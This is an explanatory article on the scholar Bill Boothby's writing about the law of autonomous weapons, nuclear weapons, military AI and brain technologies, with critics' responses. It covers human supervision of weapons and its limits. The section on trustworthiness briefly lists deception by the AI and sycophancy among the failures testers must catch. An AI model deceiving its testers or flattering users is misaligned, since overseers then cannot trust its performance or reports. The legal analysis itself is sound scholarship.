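The chapter on autonomy distinguishes highly automated weapons, which select and attack targets by following fixed instructions, from autonomous weapons, which apply artificial reasoning, first to whether something is a lawful target and then to whether attacking it would be lawful and appropriate. Boothby thought autonomous weapons were then unlikely to be able to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions by themselves in offensive attacks. They might still be lawful with a person "on the loop", who watches the machine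 and can override its decisions. That person would need to see what the machine was deciding and have the time and skill to step in.

Chehtman (2019), in *New Technologies Symposium*, reports that Boothby considered a human supervisor enough to satisfy "meaningful human control", even in offensive operations. In Geneva three years earlier, he had called that control incompatible with autonomous weapons. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he was thinking of a machine left entirely to itself in the earlier case and a supervised one in the later. The supervised arrangement is much closer to what many delegations had been asking for.

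Boothby compared the supervisor to a surgeon overseeing a robot, and also considered autopilots and driverless cars. People accept automation in these fields when it makes them safer. A weapon free of fear, anger and tiredness might likewise spare civilians, and he thought familiarity with civilian machines could make military ones less controversial. The comparison with surgery is limited, because a patient is not trying to deceive the robot and a surgical mistake seldom harms a crowd of bystanders.

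The law blog Opinio Juris discussed the book for a week in May 2019. Its announcement, *Symposium* (2019), named nine commentators, three of whom had written chapters of the book. Rain Liivoja, who had not contributed a chapter, commended Boothby's editing in *Human Enhancement Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* but disliked the separation of artificial intelligence from "artificial brains". He would have preferred a direct comparison of Boothby's views on autonomy with those of David Fidler, who wrote the chapter on brain technologies.

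Chehtman doubted that the person on the loop could do the job. Modern systems often reach decisions in ways that even their users can't follow. People also tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement, and an official who wrongly overrides the machine will personally take the blame. His example was the American Patriot missile batteries that mistakenly fired on a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. The British aircraft was a Tornado from the RAF, Boothby's own service.

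Chehtman based his last objection on Boothby's own words. Boothby accepts in the chapter that a sudden mass attack may call for decisions at a computer's speed, and a supervisor with enough time to intervene would slow the weapon and lose much of its advantage. Boothby had mentioned an alternative, in which commanders settle the limits before the mission and engineers restrict what the machine may learn. Chehtman expected armed forces to resist that too, for much the same reason.

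Wagner (2019), in *How Law and Autonomy (Should) Interact in War and Peace*, placed Boothby in the middle of the debate over autonomous weapons, since he neither promoted them nor assumed they could never comply with the law. Boothby had argued that people would remain responsible for developing, buying, testing and operating these weapons, as they are for other complicated ones. Wagner thought this treatment of blame too brief, because the programmer, the officer who deploys the weapon and the person who sets its mission may each understand only part of it, leaving nobody clearly answerable for a wrongful death.

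Boothby (2019), in *New Technologies Symposium*, conceded points to both critics. He told Chehtman "I think you are right", though much would depend on how the technology developed, and he found the machines' lack of transparency troubling. He agreed with Wagner that lines of responsibility would be hard to draw. He also urged lawyers to "quit fretting" that the law lags behind technology and to look at how the law deals with each one. His concession to Chehtman affects the legal case itself, because if the supervisor can't reliably catch mistakes and nobody has set strict limits beforehand, the weapon has to meet the requirements of targeting law on its own, and Boothby had written that it probably could not.

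## Academic posts and the later books on nuclear weapons, AI and the brain

After leaving the RAF, Boothby taught in several countries and took honorary or visiting posts at two universities. His published biographies do not give start dates for these posts, so the table gives the earliest dated mention of each.

| Institution | Role | Earliest dated mention |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Centre for Security Policy | Affiliated teacher, later Associate Fellow | December 2018; as Associate Fellow, January 2025 |
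| Australian National University | Teacher, later Honorary Professor | October 2019; as Honorary Professor, about 2021 |
| University of Southern Denmark | Teacher | October 2019 |
| University of Johannesburg | Visiting Professor | January 2025 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Co-chair of a working group on AI in nuclear command and control | 2025 or later |

The Geneva date comes from Cambridge University Press's page for *Synthetic Brain Technologies* (2018), a chapter in the collection he edited that year. A note in the collection already listed him as teaching in Australia and Denmark, and the one in Boothby's *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations* (2019) names the two universities. He kept the Australian title after gaining the Johannesburg one, since the publisher of Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's *The Law on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists both. Such posts usually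 carry few duties, and Boothby seems to have mainly written in these years, publishing four books between 2021 and 2026.

The Institute for Security and Technology's page on Boothby mentions one of the 2025 books, so the last row can't be earlier than 2025. His working group at the institute deals with norms and governance for AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which are the people, procedures and equipment a government would use to order a nuclear strike or hold one back.

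### Nuclear law for the chain of command

Boothby wrote about nuclear weapons largely for the people in that chain. In his 2019 essay he argued that every state must take constant care to spare civilians in nuclear operations. Some additional precautions, though, bind only parties to Additional Protocol I that made no "nuclear statement". Britain and certain other states had made such statements, declaring that the protocol's new rules would not apply to nuclear weapons.

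In 2021 he and Heintschel von Heinegg published *Nuclear Weapons Law* free online, and a print edition followed in January 2022. The book covers topics from sovereignty and the threat of force to the conduct of nuclear hostilities, neutrality and war crimes. They chose these topics because a national command system has to cover them. They also gave guidance on hard cases, such as a submarine commander far from home who receives an order to launch.

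Edward Elgar published its successor, *The Law on Nuclear Weapons: An International Commentary*, in May 2025. This time the two men worked with a panel of fifteen experts, some from states with nuclear weapons, some from allies that rely on those weapons, and some from states that regard them as unlawful. In *Where Would We Be with Nuclear Weapons Without International Law?* (2025), the editors wrote that they wanted everyone involved in nuclear operations to understand their legal responsibilities. They traced the book's authority to the willingness of such different people to endorse it. That willingness is less surprising because, as the editors explained in the Lieber Institute's *Is Nuclear Weapons Law Stopping the Nukes?* (2025), the book records the disagreement over whether nuclear weapons are lawful at all without resolving it.

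Boothby set out both sides of that disagreement in spring 2026 in a four-part series for *Articles of War*, the blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The case against nuclear weapons draws heavily on the principle of distinction. In *Nuclear Weapons Part I* (2026), he treats the ban on indiscriminate weapons as new in 1977, so the nuclear statements exclude it, but the ban on indiscriminate attacks is older and no statement affects it. An attack breaks that older ban if nobody can limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. Nobody can keep nuclear fallout from drifting across a border. Boothby calls the argument for illegality compelling.

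The case against a customary ban on nuclear weapons is that nine states have them and many others depend on an ally's, so there is no general practice from which a ban could have developed. In *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026), Boothby concluded that general international law neither explicitly prohibits nuclear weapons nor explicitly permits states to have or use them.

The ordinary rule on indiscriminate attacks doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it might still prohibit nearly every use of them. Boothby called this a more difficult issue and did not discuss it further. The previous August, he and Heintschel von Heinegg had written that if the protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks is customary law, any nuclear attack would be unlawful. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his usual method, which allows that a weapon may be indiscriminate in a city but lawful in the open ocean.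 The obvious test case would be a small nuclear warhead used against a warship far from land.

He also criticised the nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and they have conspicuously failed to make progress. He saw the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 74 states have joined, as an understandable "protest vote" against that failure. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and he doubted that it would lead to the destruction of a single warhead. He advised humanitarian campaigners to work through the older treaty and to aim first at slowing the arms race.

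### Conditions for a nuclear strike

One reviewer of Boothby's book on weapons regretted that he did not say which new rules he wanted, but he later did so for nuclear weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not rule out that using them might be lawful when a state's very survival was at stake. In *Nuclear Weapons Part III* (2026), Boothby proposed that states agree on a stricter list of conditions, all of which must be met before a government may contemplate a strike.

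The lives of a substantial population must be in danger; the collapse of a state as a political entity would not be enough. Diplomacy must have failed entirely, no other weapon could achieve the purpose, and success must be as close to certain as possible. The purpose must also justify all the foreseeable death and damage, counting soldiers as well as civilians. An eminent lawyer must advise unambiguously that the strike would be lawful, and the highest political authority must make the decision.

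Hardly any nuclear strike would meet these conditions, which is probably the intention. Boothby also wants leaders to take as long as they need to exhaust the alternatives, but a government that believes missiles are already on their way may have only minutes. A nuclear power might also object that publishing such conditions would weaken deterrence. Boothby presented the list as a first draft and asked readers to improve it.

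Boothby finished these three posts about two days before war broke out between the United States, Israel and Iran on 28 February 2026. In the postscript, *Nuclear Weapons Part IV* (2026), he described the prospects for disarmament as bleak, because France had announced a larger arsenal. Many people would also draw a lesson from Ukraine, which had sent the last of its nuclear warheads to Russia by 1996 and was later invaded by Russia.

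### Turning legal rules into capabilities

*AI Warfare and the Law* began in late 2023, when Boothby was reviewing Jonathan Kwik's doctoral thesis and concluded that the subject needed another book. He thought earlier treatments, including his own paper for the Harvard air warfare manual, had been too general. The US Naval War College published the book on 14 January 2025 as a free 540-page volume of its journal, *International Law Studies*.

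In *AI Warfare and the Law*, Boothby examined what AI must be able to do to comply with the law. He broke each rule of weapons law and targeting law into its elements and worked out the capability that each element requires. Critics of autonomous weapons tend to argue in broader terms. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarises, and rejects, their objection that a machine cannot read the subtle cues that identify a civilian or a soldier who is trying to surrender. Boothby's method turns that objection into tests that can be applied to a particular system.

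The rule of distinction, for example, would apply if a drone's camera picked out a man lying beside a road with a rifle next to him. He could be a soldier waiting in ambush, a soldier too badly wounded to fight, or a farmer who carries a gun and has taken cover. The law allows an attack only on the first. In his slides on the book, Boothby asks four questions about how an AI system would handle people like him.

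To distinguish combatants, civilians and those *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds, sickness or surrender), the system would have to interpret posture, movement, injuries and surroundings, perhaps through smoke or at dusk. Detecting a rifle would not help much, since all three men have one.

A program built to place every image in one of three categories will put the man in one of them, however poor the picture. To meet the requirement to recognise doubt, it must also register when its answer is unreliable.

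A system that recognises doubt must also apply the rule on doubt. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat them as one, so the system has to hold its fire or refer the case to a human. It could still fail to do this, for instance if its engineers had programmed it to attack whenever "soldier" was the most likely answer, even if doubt remained.

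Finally, he asks whether biometrics are reliable. Even if they are, matching a face to a known enemy officer identifies the man but does not show whether he is wounded.

Buildings and equipment raise different problems. A tank is a military objective by its nature, and testing can show whether a system recognises tanks. A bridge may become a military objective because of where it stands or what the enemy intends to do with it, so the system would need to understand the wider operation and predict the enemy's plans. Boothby suggests that a human briefing before the mission might help the system understand the wider operation.

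The method identifies what to test but doesn't set how well a system must perform, such as whether one mistaken identification in a hundred is acceptable or only one in ten thousand. Boothby returned to this issue in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which he wrote after a US Cyber Command legal conference. He was concerned about "black box" systems, whose route from input to output nobody can explain. Such a system may do well in tests for the wrong reasons. For example, if most of the soldiers in its training pictures stood in desert, it might have learned to recognise sand rather than soldiers.

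He expected states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggested that they set a minimum for each use. On a scale of zero to ten, a system advising on whether to launch a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and most systems connected with force would need a high score. But there is no agreed way to measure trustworthiness, as he partly acknowledged by pointing to research still under way. He also wanted testers to have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, including bias, hacking, misreading of the task, deception by the AI and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Testers could not be sure that such a list was complete, especially if the system could deceive them.

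### Why the commander is only part of the answer

Boothby had noticed that conference speakers, when asked who is responsible for an AI weapon, too often replied that the commander always is. James Kraska of the US Naval War College is among those who defend that view, arguing that there is no accountability gap because the commander is directly and individually accountable for every means of warfare he uses (article abstract in International Law Reporter, 2021).

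Boothby's fullest reply is in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), a tribute to the scholar who led the Harvard manual. He started from Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, which makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The article therefore presupposes that the commander could have known and acted.

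Fast weapons undermine both assumptions. Boothby cited an estimate that Russia's Zircon missile flies about 400 kilometres at roughly six times the speed of sound, which gives a ship a little over three minutes from launch to impact. If only an AI system can respond in time and nobody can see how it decides, the commander may learn of a mistake only after the explosion. Boothby also noted in his slides that a machine cannot bear criminal responsibility, so when it kills the wrong people there may be no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander could answer for.

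Boothby thought that a commander who refused to use a weapon because he did not understand it might himself be negligent in an emergency, if the weapon seemed likely to save the unit. He also gave a more ordinary example, in which a junior member of the team enters one wrong coordinate and no superior has time to check it. He could not see on what basis the blame should then pass up the chain of command.

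He favoured Rule 44 of the *Oslo Manual*, another of Dinstein's projects, under which everyone involved in an operation with autonomous weapons, including the commander, is responsible for his or her own role. Senior levels of command would answer for the plans, equipment and instructions they prepared in advance, and junior levels for carrying them out.

In the book, Boothby extended this to people who work on a weapon before it reaches a commander. Designers and manufacturers should build systems that show when they are working badly. Testers have to use realistic data and tasks to show that the system will perform, not merely that it can. Legal reviewers assess the system for the circumstances in which the forces intend to use it, and must review it again if those circumstances change. Procurement officials should not buy a system that fails the review, and the ministry has to tell units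 about any limits on its use. A commander may then assume that the system is lawful within those limits.

To decide whether one of these people is at fault, Boothby asks whether the act was part of the person's duties, whether he or she fell below the required standard, and whether a bad outcome followed. He then considers whether the person deserves blame, who else contributed, and what the primary cause was. If a tester skipped the trials in poor light and the drone later killed the wounded man at dusk, the tester would be an obvious candidate for blame, and the manager who cut the testing budget might be another.

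It is less clear what would happen to either of them. International crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the tester was only careless. Boothby's slides list other areas of law that might apply, including contract, negligence, product liability, employment law and service discipline. These vary from country to country, and the dead man's family may have no practical way to use them. Boothby's scheme is better than Kraska's at matching blame to what people could control, but under Kraska's there is always someone to hold responsible. Wagner's worry that nobody may clearly answer for a death therefore applies more to Boothby's scheme.

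### Existing law and the 2026 decision on new rules

Van Coller reviewed the book for the *South African Yearbook of International Law* and found it well reasoned and useful to people who develop, buy or use military AI. He noted that Boothby supported neither an absolute ban nor unrestricted development, and warned that readers new to the law of armed conflict might struggle with the more doctrinal parts.

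Van Coller also observed that Boothby wrote primarily from NATO's perspective, though van Coller did not discuss the implications. This perspective seems to matter because NATO members were not the main combatants in any of the recent conflicts involving AI that van Coller listed: Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine, Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Gaza. Boothby's scheme also depends on competent testers, legal reviewers and procurement officials, and many armed forces have few or none.

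According to van Coller, Boothby concentrated on existing rules because he thought it was probably unrealistic to expect new law on military AI soon. Boothby wrote in his slides that states at the Geneva talks were discussing possible texts, which might prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. He called the outcome uncertain.

Pressure for new rules continued, and on 21 November 2026 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

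So far Boothby's forecast has held. Nearly two years after the book appeared there was no new treaty, and under the agreed timetable even a draft may not be ready before late 2028. But the November decision makes new rules by the end of the decade more plausible than they looked when he was writing. Even with new rules, armies would probably still have to work out what the principle of distinction requires of a machine.

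### Brain technologies

Boothby next turned to devices connected to the human brain, which GCSP lists as the current focus of his research. Edward Elgar published his 454-page *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* on 15 May 2026. The training site's profile, *Bill Boothby*, calls it his tenth book. He has nine separate titles, including the two on nuclear law that he wrote or edited with Heintschel von Heinegg. The total is ten if it includes either the 2016 second edition of *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* or the *Leuven Manual*, which he co-edited.

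The book covers artificial brains and brain-computer interfaces, which monitor brain activity and may also influence it. David Fidler's chapter in the 2018 collection had paired the same two subjects. Interfaces have since moved closer to military use. In *Warfare at the speed of thought*, Gielas (2025) writes that the United States, China and others are field-testing them.

As he did with AI, Boothby starts from the existing rules and works out how they apply. He considers weapons that a soldier controls by thought, direct communication between two brains, the enhancement of soldiers' brains, and which devices the law forbids an army to use on its enemies. He also surveys the positions of states and international bodies and discusses broader questions of identity, security and autonomy.

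Existing law can be hard to apply to thought-controlled weapons. The rules on precautions are written for someone who checks a target, decides to attack and then acts. A brain interface might pick up an impulse that the soldier would have suppressed a moment later, and a court would have to decide whether he intended to fire. The Geneva Conventions forbid captors to coerce prisoners into giving information, but a device that reads a prisoner's brain activity might obtain it without any questioning.

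Boothby's approach suits cases like these if the old rules give an answer once someone has worked through the details. Others doubt that the rules always will. In *Neurotechnology & the law*, published four months after his book, Lloyd and Lambert (2026) found "profound gaps" in the law on who counts as a combatant, when commanders are responsible and who is criminally liable.
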